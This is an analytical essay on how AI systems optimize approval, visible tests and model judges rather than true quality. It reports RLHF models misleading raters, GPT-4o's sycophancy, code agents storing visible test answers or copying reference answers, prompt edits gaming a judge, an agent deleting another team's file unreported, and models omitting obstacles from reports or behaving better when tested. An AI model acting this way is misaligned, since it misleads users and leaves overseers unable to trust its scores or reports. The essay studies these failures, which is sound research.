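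Training on approval is usually done with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's ratings supplies the score. More ratings make the reward model better at predicting approval, but they don't make approval a better measure of considered judgment.

### Errors that raters miss

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model more convincing without making it more correct. They chose tasks with known answers so they could count the raters' mistakes. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

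Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own tests. Raters in both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct.

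| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' overall error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on verdicts about similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

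Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The raters put in no less effort with the trained model, using the full three minutes on answers from both versions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. In the reading task, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote.

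The programming reward also shows why agreement with raters is weak evidence for a score. Wen and colleagues chose the two-test reward because it resembled how their raters checked programs. Raters' verdicts correlated with the reward at 0.59, with one another at 0.63, and with actual correctness at only 0.49. A designer who validated the reward against human ratings would have found it nearly as good as another human, without learning that it missed the same kinds of errors the raters did.

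The reading results need a large qualification. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, went through the study's code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the passage. Neither the model nor its scorer could usually tell a right answer from a wrong one, so training had little to improve except how the argument sounded. (The first author of the original study told them that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole text either.)

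Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the two reading settings with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward also rose. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human raters or rerun the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were also cut short. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary training.

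The raters still made mistakes, but they had three minutes to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that training can raise approval when it cannot raise correctness, but poor evidence that it does so when a correct answer is within reach. A loop that writes personal advice may often be unable to raise correctness, because neither the model nor the rater has the other person's account of a quarrel.

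### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented failure of approval as a measure in a deployed product involved this kind of conversation. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began returning users to the previous version the next day.

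In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Three days later, it explained more of the mechanism in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the handling of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

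Changes that are harmless separately can reward flattery when combined. Suppose a flattering reply loses 1 point on the primary signal and gains 2 points on a signal that favours agreeable answers. If one change gives the second signal a weight of 0.3, flattery lowers the total score by 0.4 points, and training discourages it. If a second change of the same size raises the weight to 0.6, flattery raises the total score by 0.2 points. A team that tested each change separately would find no problem with either. OpenAI published no such figures and described its explanation as an early assessment, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

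Several checks missed the problem before launch. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used in deployment decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing results, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

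The A/B test was a weak check on this particular change because its metrics included thumbs ratings, so it partly measured what the update had begun to reward. A gold measure has to be able to show a failure even when the proxy improves, and users' immediate approval could hardly do that here. The only warning came from people who had used the model at length and could not quantify their unease. OpenAI has since called the launch the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when A/B results look good.

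### Sycophancy since the update

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how common sycophancy was and how people rated it. On general requests for advice, the 11 models tested explicitly endorsed what the user had done 47% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other users vote on who was at fault. All of the posters had been voted at fault, but the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

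In one experiment, 804 people read a dispute and a reply that either supported the user or sided with the forum's verdict. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Sycophantic replies made people more certain that they were in the right, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 1 point in the second. They also made people less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet in both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

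A loop that selected on those quality ratings would probably become more sycophantic from its first step. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction might not prevent this, because if people are more likely to return to a model that sides with them, measuring satisfaction by return visits would also reward flattery. The experiments measured only whether people intended to return, so they don't show whether users eventually tire of flattery.

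Chandna and colleagues distinguish feedback from users, as in the GPT-4o case, from feedback from hired annotators. An annotator has less reason to enjoy hearing that someone else behaved well. But the participants who read about a stranger's dispute also preferred the flattering reply. The researchers had asked them to answer from the user's point of view, which may have given them some of the user's enjoyment.

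The first experiment establishes harm more clearly than the second, in which participants discussed their own conflicts and gave only their own account. Some of them may have been in the right, so the results show that the model changed their judgment but not that it made each of them wrong. The version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 reports a 49% difference between models and people and includes three experiments with 2,405 participants. This research did not test the leading models of late 2026, which may be more or less sycophantic.

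### Persuasion

An output can also win approval by changing the rater's mind about the subject. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. Most concerned British policy questions, and participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had picked the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. In a later experiment, relative to a control conversation on an unrelated topic, AI raised more than three times as much for a charity as professional canvassers did.

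Participants in this study rated their conversation partner afterwards. Those ratings resemble the feedback a self-improving loop might collect, although the participants were not grading text for a training run and the researchers had told the AI to persuade. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' sense of having learned a lot.

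Volume seems to explain much of the AI's advantage. It wrote 294 words per message against the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and message length, it made only about 12 claims, and its lead over debaters who had extra coaching disappeared. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned also fell by almost 12 points each. A loop that trained on such ratings would reward the model for adding claims, whether or not they were true. The rubric-trained medical model's answers similarly grew to nearly three times their original length.

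Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. An approval rating taken at the end of a conversation may therefore record an opinion that the rater will not hold for long. The later opinion is not necessarily more considered, since people forget good arguments as well as bad ones.

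### When the standard itself moves

Raters' values can also change. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it "value capture" when a simplified metric replaces a richer value. Someone might take up writing to say something true and end up wanting high reader ratings. In a self-improving loop, this could happen to the raters, the designer, or a team that starts out caring about good prose and ends up talking only about its win rate.

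In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong in such cases but asks exactly what. A metric always leaves out part of what people value, but it can still be useful when the full value is too complicated to measure. Neth therefore looks for the conditions under which maximizing a proxy leads to worse outcomes.

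The starting point is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that maximizing an incomplete proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum. Their condition for when this does serious harm rules out any value that has a floor, although a proxy can plainly fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance holds if every best attainable state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then cannot lead to the best outcome.
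- Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and every attainable state that minimizes this feature is worse than the start. Maximizing the proxy then eventually does more harm than leaving things alone.

Neth's example has two features, x and y, with true value x + y and a resource limit of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Neth suggests happiness and beauty as the features, but for an advice-giving model they could be agreeableness and candour. The highest true value within the limit is about 6.64, with both features at 3.32. Optimizing a proxy that counts only x drives y to zero and x to 4.25 from any starting point.

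| Starting point (x, y) | True value at the start | True value after maximizing x | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | +0.25 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | −1.75 |

Optimizing the same proxy slightly improves a poor adviser but ruins a good one, because the good adviser has more to lose of the quality that the proxy leaves out. In a loop that runs for many rounds, a proxy's early success is therefore no reason to keep using it. Neth favours stopping when true value starts to fall and building a new proxy, but points out that this requires someone to notice the fall.

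Drift is harder to notice if the raters' standard moves along with the output. Suppose readers prefer an amount of ornament s and rate a story with ornament b at 10 − (b − s)². They start with s = 2, and the loop always writes with one unit more ornament than they prefer. After each round, their taste s moves halfway toward b. In the fifth round, s is 4 and b is 5. The readers still rate the story 9, as they did in every earlier round, but new readers with the original taste would rate it 1.

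Neth's model does not cover changing tastes because it holds true value fixed. If tastes change, somebody has to decide whether the old taste or the new one is the target. People also acquire good tastes through exposure, and a reader who learns to enjoy difficult prose has not necessarily lost anything. Whether readers endorse the change once they know its cause would be relevant. The experiments on sycophancy and persuasion show that a single conversation can shift a judgment, but they did not track how raters' standards change over repeated rounds of training.

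### Whose approval, and how to combine it

Even if every rater is careful and has stable tastes, the target is incomplete until the designer says how to combine their verdicts. Suppose ten readers rate a terse text and an ornate one out of 10:

| Readers | Terse text | Ornate text |
|---|---|---|
| Six readers | 7 | 6 |
| Four readers | 3 | 9 |
| Mean of all ten | 5.4 | 7.2 |

A majority vote picks the terse text, six to four, and so does the median rating (7 against 6). The mean picks the ornate text because the four readers who prefer it care much more. Choosing the text with the higher minimum rating also favors the ornate one, which nobody rates below 6. Even though all ten readers have reported their tastes accurately, a loop could be faithful under one rule and unfaithful under another.

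Neither averaging scores nor taking a majority vote is obviously right. Averaging counts a six-point gap six times as much as a one-point gap, which makes sense only if readers use the scale in the same way. It also gives more influence to people who tend to give extreme scores, including those who exaggerate on purpose. A majority vote avoids these problems by ignoring the strength of each reader's preference.

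Designers often make this choice without noticing. A reward model trained on pairwise preferences learns only which text each person preferred, so from these ten readers it learns that the terse text wins 60% of the time. More data of the same kind would never show how strongly the minority prefers the other text. Strong optimization then makes things worse for the minority, because the loop produces the higher-scoring style nearly every time despite the 60–40 split in taste.

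The loop could also give each reader the style they prefer, which would raise the mean to 7.8, higher than for either text alone. OpenAI moved in this direction after the GPT-4o episode, noting that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference". Matching a reader's taste in prose seems harmless, but a system that learns individual preferences for advice may learn which users most enjoy agreement.

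Disagreement among readers also makes it harder to test a judge, human or machine. A judge that gives one verdict for everybody can match at most 60% of individual readers on the pair of texts above, but could match 90% on a pair that splits readers nine to one. Low accuracy on contested pairs may therefore mean either that the judge is bad or that the readers are divided. To tell which, a designer can ask the judge to predict the share of readers who will prefer each text and compare this with the actual share. A test set that keeps only the pairs on which raters agree avoids the problem, but it doesn't measure how well the judge handles contested pairs. These may be common in fiction, since general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance.

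### Approval after reflection

Someone could object that all these failures concern hasty or ill-informed approval. If a reader has had enough time, knows the relevant facts and still approves on reflection, there may be nothing left for the reader to be wrong about. For a subjective target this is correct, more or less by definition, because that kind of approval is the target. It would be a mistake to treat every human verdict as a distorted signal of some hidden quality that is independent of what people would think on reflection.

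The experiments suggest what approval "on reflection" would require. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues took the true answers from groups of three to five people with no time limit. In the personal disputes, reflection would include hearing from the other person, whom the sycophantic replies mentioned less often. After a persuasive conversation, it would mean checking the claims and waiting for the immediate effect to wear off. All of this takes considerable time and effort, so a loop can use reflective approval as an occasional check at most.

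Giving raters more information to reflect on does not remove every problem. If the information comes from the system being evaluated, more of it may only persuade them more. Informed raters may also be the wrong people to ask. A publisher of popular fiction, for example, might reasonably side with general readers when they disagree with trained ones. Reflection might not bring the two groups to agree, so the designer would still have to choose a rule for combining their verdicts.

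Quick approval measures some targets better than others. If the aim is a joke that makes people laugh, their first reaction is nearly the target itself, and a panel that deliberated for a week would be a worse measure. But the value of advice depends partly on what happens after the person acts on it. A user who gives a thumbs-up at the end of a chat about a family quarrel doesn't yet know what effect apologizing, or not apologizing, will have.

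## Agents that search for better code and prompts against a visible score

Telling approval apart from considered judgment takes time and money. The equivalent comparison in programming takes much less of both, because a researcher can write two sets of tests. An agent, meaning a language model that can run programs and edit files, improves its code against one set. The researcher keeps the other as a hidden test, which the agent cannot see and which is not used to choose among its changes.

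In this kind of loop, an agent edits a program or another model's prompt and keeps the version with the best visible score. Someone outside the loop chooses the scoring method, so it stays fixed throughout the search, unlike in loops where agents write their own tests.

### Gains that vanish on hidden tasks

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 study from the ICLR machine-learning conference, counts how often agents raise a visible score without making a real improvement. The researchers analysed thousands of runs of three frontier models in five agent configurations. In KernelBench, agents tried to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics processors. In ALE-Bench, they worked on algorithms for optimization problems. The agents saw scores only for a public set of tasks, and the researchers used a hidden set to represent real use.

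The public score rose but the hidden score did not in 73.8% of the KernelBench optimizations and 46.8% of those in ALE-Bench. This was more common in longer searches, occurring in 26.4% of runs after 10 steps and 57.8% after 100.

The study calls all of these cases reward hacking, but the count includes ordinary overfitting as well as deliberate gaming. Suppose an agent tries changes that have no real effect, while the measured score varies at random. Keeping the best of 10 changes gives an apparent gain of about 1.5 standard deviations, and keeping the best of 100 gives about 2.5. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. On the hidden tasks, the chosen version would do no better than the original about half the time, and the study would count those runs as hacked even though the agent had exploited nothing. Designers need to know how often a visible gain fails to carry over to the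 hidden tasks, and the count shows this, but it cannot separate a lucky measurement from code written to fit particular tests.

The rise in hacked runs between 10 and 100 steps could also have more than one explanation. A run can count as hacked only once its public score has gone up, and more runs will have found some public gain by step 100. Suppose that at step 10, 40 runs out of 100 have a public gain and 26 of those gains reflect no real improvement, while at step 100, 88 runs have a public gain and 58 of those reflect no real improvement. The share of hacked runs has more than doubled, but the share of public gains that are empty is about two-thirds at both points. Another possibility is that long searches destroy real gains made earlier, and the two percentages fit both explanations equally well. In either case, more of the finished programs have a misleading score.

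The researchers also tested retrospection, in which the agent stops to review its own work, either at random moments or when the public score jumps. This lowered the rate of empty gains on KernelBench by about 17 to 19 points in some cases. It had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench, where the rate rose in some settings. The benchmarks may differ because a sudden jump in speed is suspicious in itself, while an algorithm can overfit through many small, plausible improvements. The agent also can't see the hidden tasks during its review, so it has little evidence to judge by. Even a 19-point cut from the KernelBench average would leave more than half of the optimizations with an empty gain.

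### Features that work alone but not together

An empty gain can also come from a half-built program. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 pieces of software from written specifications. The smallest was a parser for the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, and the largest was an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

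The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test might do all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations to work, and the reference program passes both sets of tests. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

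$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

The experiments covered about 2,000 runs with three coding agents: Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode running several other models. Most visible scores came close to 100%, but hidden scores varied widely. On tasks with a reference program under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one.

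In their summary, Zhao and colleagues say the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. Their detailed results give 27 points at the 90th percentile, so the figure describes the worst tenth of runs rather than a typical run. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Difficulty also depends on how a program's features interact and how neatly it divides into parts.

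Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some gap. This difference didn't show in the visible scores because weak and strong models alike passed nearly all the visible tests. A team that switched to a cheaper model and looked only at its test report would see almost no drop in performance. The tests date from May 2026, and newer models may do better, but a full visible score would still be poor evidence of that.

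The search method affected the results, but none of the three methods closed the gap. AIDE explores several branches and expands the best one, Linear keeps refining a single program, and Autoresearch refines a single program while remembering the best version so far. With Codex, AIDE produced the highest hidden score and Autoresearch the largest gap. With OpenCode, AIDE produced the largest gap. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points under all three methods. Zhao and colleagues work at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE, but these results do not particularly favor AIDE.

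More searching did not reliably close the gap either. The typical gap stayed above zero at every step, and the worst gaps often grew. In one search for a C compiler, for example, AIDE had already produced a partly working compiler of 7,900 lines when the agent wrote another program that stored the expected results of the visible tests and returned them. AIDE selected the second program because its visible score was higher.

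| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, partly working version | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| C compiler, stored results | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Database with separately built features | 100% | 35% | 65 |

The target fell from 43% to zero in a single selection step. A weaker search that had never found the second program would have delivered a better compiler. (The table also shows the limits of the gap as a measure. The partly working compiler has a small gap and still fails more than half of the hidden tests.)

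Deliberate exploits like the stored results were rare. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs by type of failure, far more resembled the database, in which each feature had its own code and could not share information with the others. A human programmer working to a deadline could produce the same thing without intending to deceive. A positive gap, which Zhao and colleagues say reflects gaming, would also appear if an agent tried to build the whole system but lacked the skill.

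They checked this by showing agents some tests of combined features. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents had been able to do the work but had lacked a reason to. On several other tasks the gap barely changed, which suggests that the agents couldn't get the combinations to work. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, perhaps because the extra tests required conflicting changes to closely connected code. Adding visible tests therefore helps most when an agent has neglected something it can do.

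Parts of a story can work separately but fail together, just as software features can. A judge might find good dialogue, vivid description and a clear ending in a story whose characters behave inconsistently from one scene to the next. A hidden test exposes that kind of fault in software in seconds, but someone has to read the whole story to find it in fiction.

### Prompt searches with a model as judge

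In many office tasks, no program can check the whole answer, so a language model supplies part of the score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of prompt searches for contract analysis, compliance review and ratings of code quality. One model proposes an edit to a prompt, software tests the new prompt on a set of cases, and the loop keeps the edit if the score on the training cases does not drop.

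An early loop meant to improve a judge ended up promoting a prompt with no rubric. The judge rated qualities of codebases from 1 to 5, and its score was the mean absolute error, the average distance between its ratings and the reference ratings. One edit replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge then returned prose without ratings. The surrounding software treated this as a formatting problem and filled in a 3 for every quality, which lowered the error from 0.96 to 0.92.

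A constant answer can beat an informative judge because mean absolute error doesn't reward putting items in the right order. Suppose experts rate four codebases 2, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that ranks them perfectly but rates each one point too high has an error of 1, while answering 3 every time has an error of 0.5. A measure of correlation would have given the constant answer no credit. The loop did what its score rewarded, and the fault lay in the score and in error handling that nobody had thought of as part of the score.

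In another loop, run on the compliance suites, a judge model compared the agent's explanations with a human reviewer's. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a stock passage full of terms that the judge model scored highly. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. The edit broke no rule and used no hidden information, and a person looking only at the scores could not have distinguished it from a real improvement.

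The wording trick may well have worked as described, but the size of the jump between those two percentages is uncertain. No single number of cases below 65 can give both percentages, and each compliance suite has fewer than 20 cases. The rates before and after must therefore cover different numbers of cases or pool several suites.

Wahi also describes errors that the judge did not cause. A data-processing fault had marked some defective contracts as compliant, so an agent that correctly noticed missing tax clauses lost points. The loop then removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt. In a suite of 47 contract cases, an agent with access to files found saved reference answers, copied them and scored 100%. The same agent scored 68.1% without that access. The suite included a case that no honest answer could pass, which revealed the copying.

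The best sign of real improvement comes from the largest suite, which has 100 contract-editing cases. Wahi kept 19 cases out of the search and used the other 81 for training. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out ones. Wahi considers the similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence, but the held-out gain amounts to two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged suite typically changed the result by up to one case.

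The same judge also scored both sets. Held-out cases can reveal an edit that memorizes the training examples, but not one that exploits the judge, because that works on new cases too. For example, a stock opening full of terms the judge favours could raise both pass rates by the same amount. To rule this out, Wahi would have needed people, or a judge with different weaknesses, to grade the held-out answers.

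The attempts to improve the judge are informative for a similar reason. Over six rounds, Wahi's loop tried to bring the judge's ratings of 54 codebases closer to the reference ratings:

| Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| Score limits for one kind of memory fault | 25 | 0.69 |
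| Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| Score limits for another kind of fault | 23 | 0.72 |
| Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewording a rubric doesn't help, but that making the judge give its reasons before its score does. This is plausible, because a model that writes its score first may go on to defend it. But the gain over the original rubric is only three codebases out of 54. Senior engineers rated just 15 of the 54, and a model tuned to imitate them rated the other 39, so for most of the set the table shows how closely one model agrees with another.

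Earlier tuning on those 15 codebases had reached 80% agreement, or 12 matches. On the full set of 54, the judge matched 28, or 52%. If the original 12 still matched in the full run, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting. Some of it could come from the change in who or what supplied the ratings.

Wahi is the report's only author and used one family of models, small suites and single runs. The report is also inconsistent about the empty rubric. It lists the rubric among 13 changes that automatic checks rejected or reversed, but elsewhere describes the loop promoting it and a person catching it. The report is good evidence that these failures occur in working systems, but weak evidence of how often. Its clearest lesson for subjective targets is that a loop can easily satisfy a judge of explanations, since a reference explanation is only one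 of many good ones.

### Searches with an exact checker

The same kind of search has also produced undisputed improvements. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has language models propose edits to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice.

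The check on this result leaves almost no room for gaming. Number the 16 entries of each matrix. A method with 48 multiplications forms 48 products, each of which multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second. Each entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of those products. The method is correct if

$$\sum_{r=1}^{48} u_{ir}\, v_{jr}\, w_{kr} = t_{ijk} \qquad \text{for all } i, j, k \text{ from 1 to 16}$$

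Here u and v are the weights of entries i and j in product r, and w is the weight of product r in entry k of the answer. The number t is 1 if the product of entries i and j belongs in entry k, and 0 otherwise. This gives 4,096 equations. If they all hold exactly, the method works for every pair of matrices.

The check on the matrix method covers every case in which someone might use it, but a test suite only samples a program's behaviour. A GPU kernel can therefore give the right answer quickly on every test input and fail on others. KernelBench and AlphaEvolve both use automatic scores, yet almost three-quarters of KernelBench's optimizations still had empty gains, so an automatic score is not enough.

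AlphaEvolve's result on the kissing number can be checked in a similar way. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. A computer can confirm it by comparing all 175,528 pairs of spheres, but the arithmetic must be exact. If the checker allowed overlaps below some tolerance, a strong search could fit in another sphere by making many spheres overlap slightly, and the record would be false.

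Formal proofs extend this approach to arguments. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to solve three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. However long a model searches for a Lean proof, the extra search cannot make an invalid proof valid.

Translating ordinary mathematics into Lean can still introduce errors. People translated the Olympiad problems by hand. If a translator mistakenly includes two contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows, and Lean will correctly accept a proof of a statement nobody intended. Lean also doesn't measure whether a theorem is interesting or a proof is illuminating. Those are subjective targets, and a loop that rewarded the number of accepted theorems could produce many trivial ones.

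Google also used AlphaEvolve to find a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, scoring candidates in a simulator. A simulator can be wrong, so the score was less exact and the result less certain than for the matrix method. After putting the rule into use, Google measured its effect on the machines and reported that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. This measurement was separate from the search and concerned the outcome Google wanted.

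In the mathematical cases, the proxy and the target are nearly the same, so the error term X in P = T + X is close to zero and stronger selection does no harm. In the data-centre case, the error could have been large, but a later measurement could have exposed it. Nobody had to trust the program that ran the search in any of these cases, because other people could examine the finished method, proof or rule.

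Software can check only parts of a subjective target, such as whether every quotation in an essay appears in its source or whether a sonnet has fourteen lines. These checks are useful because they remove some ways of gaming the rest of the score, but they don't measure whether the essay is worth reading. If they become the whole score, the loop isn't rewarded for preserving anything else, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted qualities predicts.

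### How often current agents cheat

Some of the evidence on cheating agents comes from models that are no longer the newest. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models in May 2026 on multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. According to Zhao and colleagues, it found that reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a survey from MIRI, a research institute known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, concluded that modern agents "often cheat". It quotes Thaman's finding that in 72% of hacking episodes the model's written reasoning gave an explicit rationale for the exploit, often treating it as legitimate problem-solving.

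In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, published in TechRadar on 6 December, Cawley (2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The source is almost certainly the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety results from the AI security company Gray Swan, because its subject and timing match the article's. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, dates the tracker's launch to the Tuesday of that week, 1 December.

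Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and each variant of a scenario runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

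Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives results from both ends of the ranking, and Gray Swan lists several more:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
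| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, so the headline is right about those two companies compared with their rivals. It would be wrong about new models in general. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the subject of a Gray Swan report dated 12 November 2026, cheated in almost a fifth of runs. Both Gemini 4 models had lower rates than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which might indicate progress, but Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line, so the models differ in size as well as generation.

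The lowest rates may also come from very few cheating runs. If every scenario had one variant, each model would have 125 runs, and 0.8% would be a single run. Some scenarios must have more than one variant, because 1.1% isn't a multiple of 0.8%, but the difference between Astra and Sol could still be luck. The difference between 1% and 50% is too large to be explained that way.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether each scenario is fair. Deciding whether an agent cheated is also difficult, and both people and model judges make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known shortcuts in coding and terminal tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This makes the count of cheating more reliable for the planted shortcuts, though an agent may find others.

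The best score warrants particular caution. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested (evaluation awareness) than GPT-6 Astra did, and that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will cheat less often in tests than in use. Nobody has shown that this happened in Gray Swan's scenarios, and the 0.8% may be accurate, but it can't be used to estimate the rate in unobserved work.

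A low cheating rate doesn't mean that visible scores are trustworthy, because an agent that never cheats can still build a database whose features don't work together, or keep a change that only looked faster. Gray Swan counts misconduct, while the ICLR study counts gains that fail to carry over and SpecBench measures the difference between two pass rates.

A search also makes rare cheating more likely to affect the result. If each attempt independently has a 0.8% chance of cheating, a search of 100 attempts has a 55% chance of including at least one that cheats. At 4.1%, the chance is about 98%. A loop that keeps the top scorer will select a cheating attempt if it has the highest visible score, just as AIDE selected the compiler with the stored results over the one that partly worked.

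## Systems that grade their own progress

In the code and prompt searches, someone outside the loop chose the score. Many self-improving systems also write their own tests, grade their own outputs or produce the examples for their next round of training. An outside score can be wrong too, but its errors need not be related to the system's. A model that grades its own work tends to overlook the mistakes it made in producing it. Similarly, a programmer who misreads a specification and writes tests from the same misreading will see incorrect code pass every test.

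Suppose 20 of 100 proposed changes are harmful, and the tests pass every good change. If independent tests miss 10% of the harmful changes, they accept 82 changes, of which 2 are harmful. Now suppose the tests are based on the same misunderstanding as half of the harmful changes, so they miss all of those and still miss 10% of the rest. They then accept 91 changes, of which 11 are harmful. The pass rate rises from 82% to 91% only because the tests catch fewer harmful changes.

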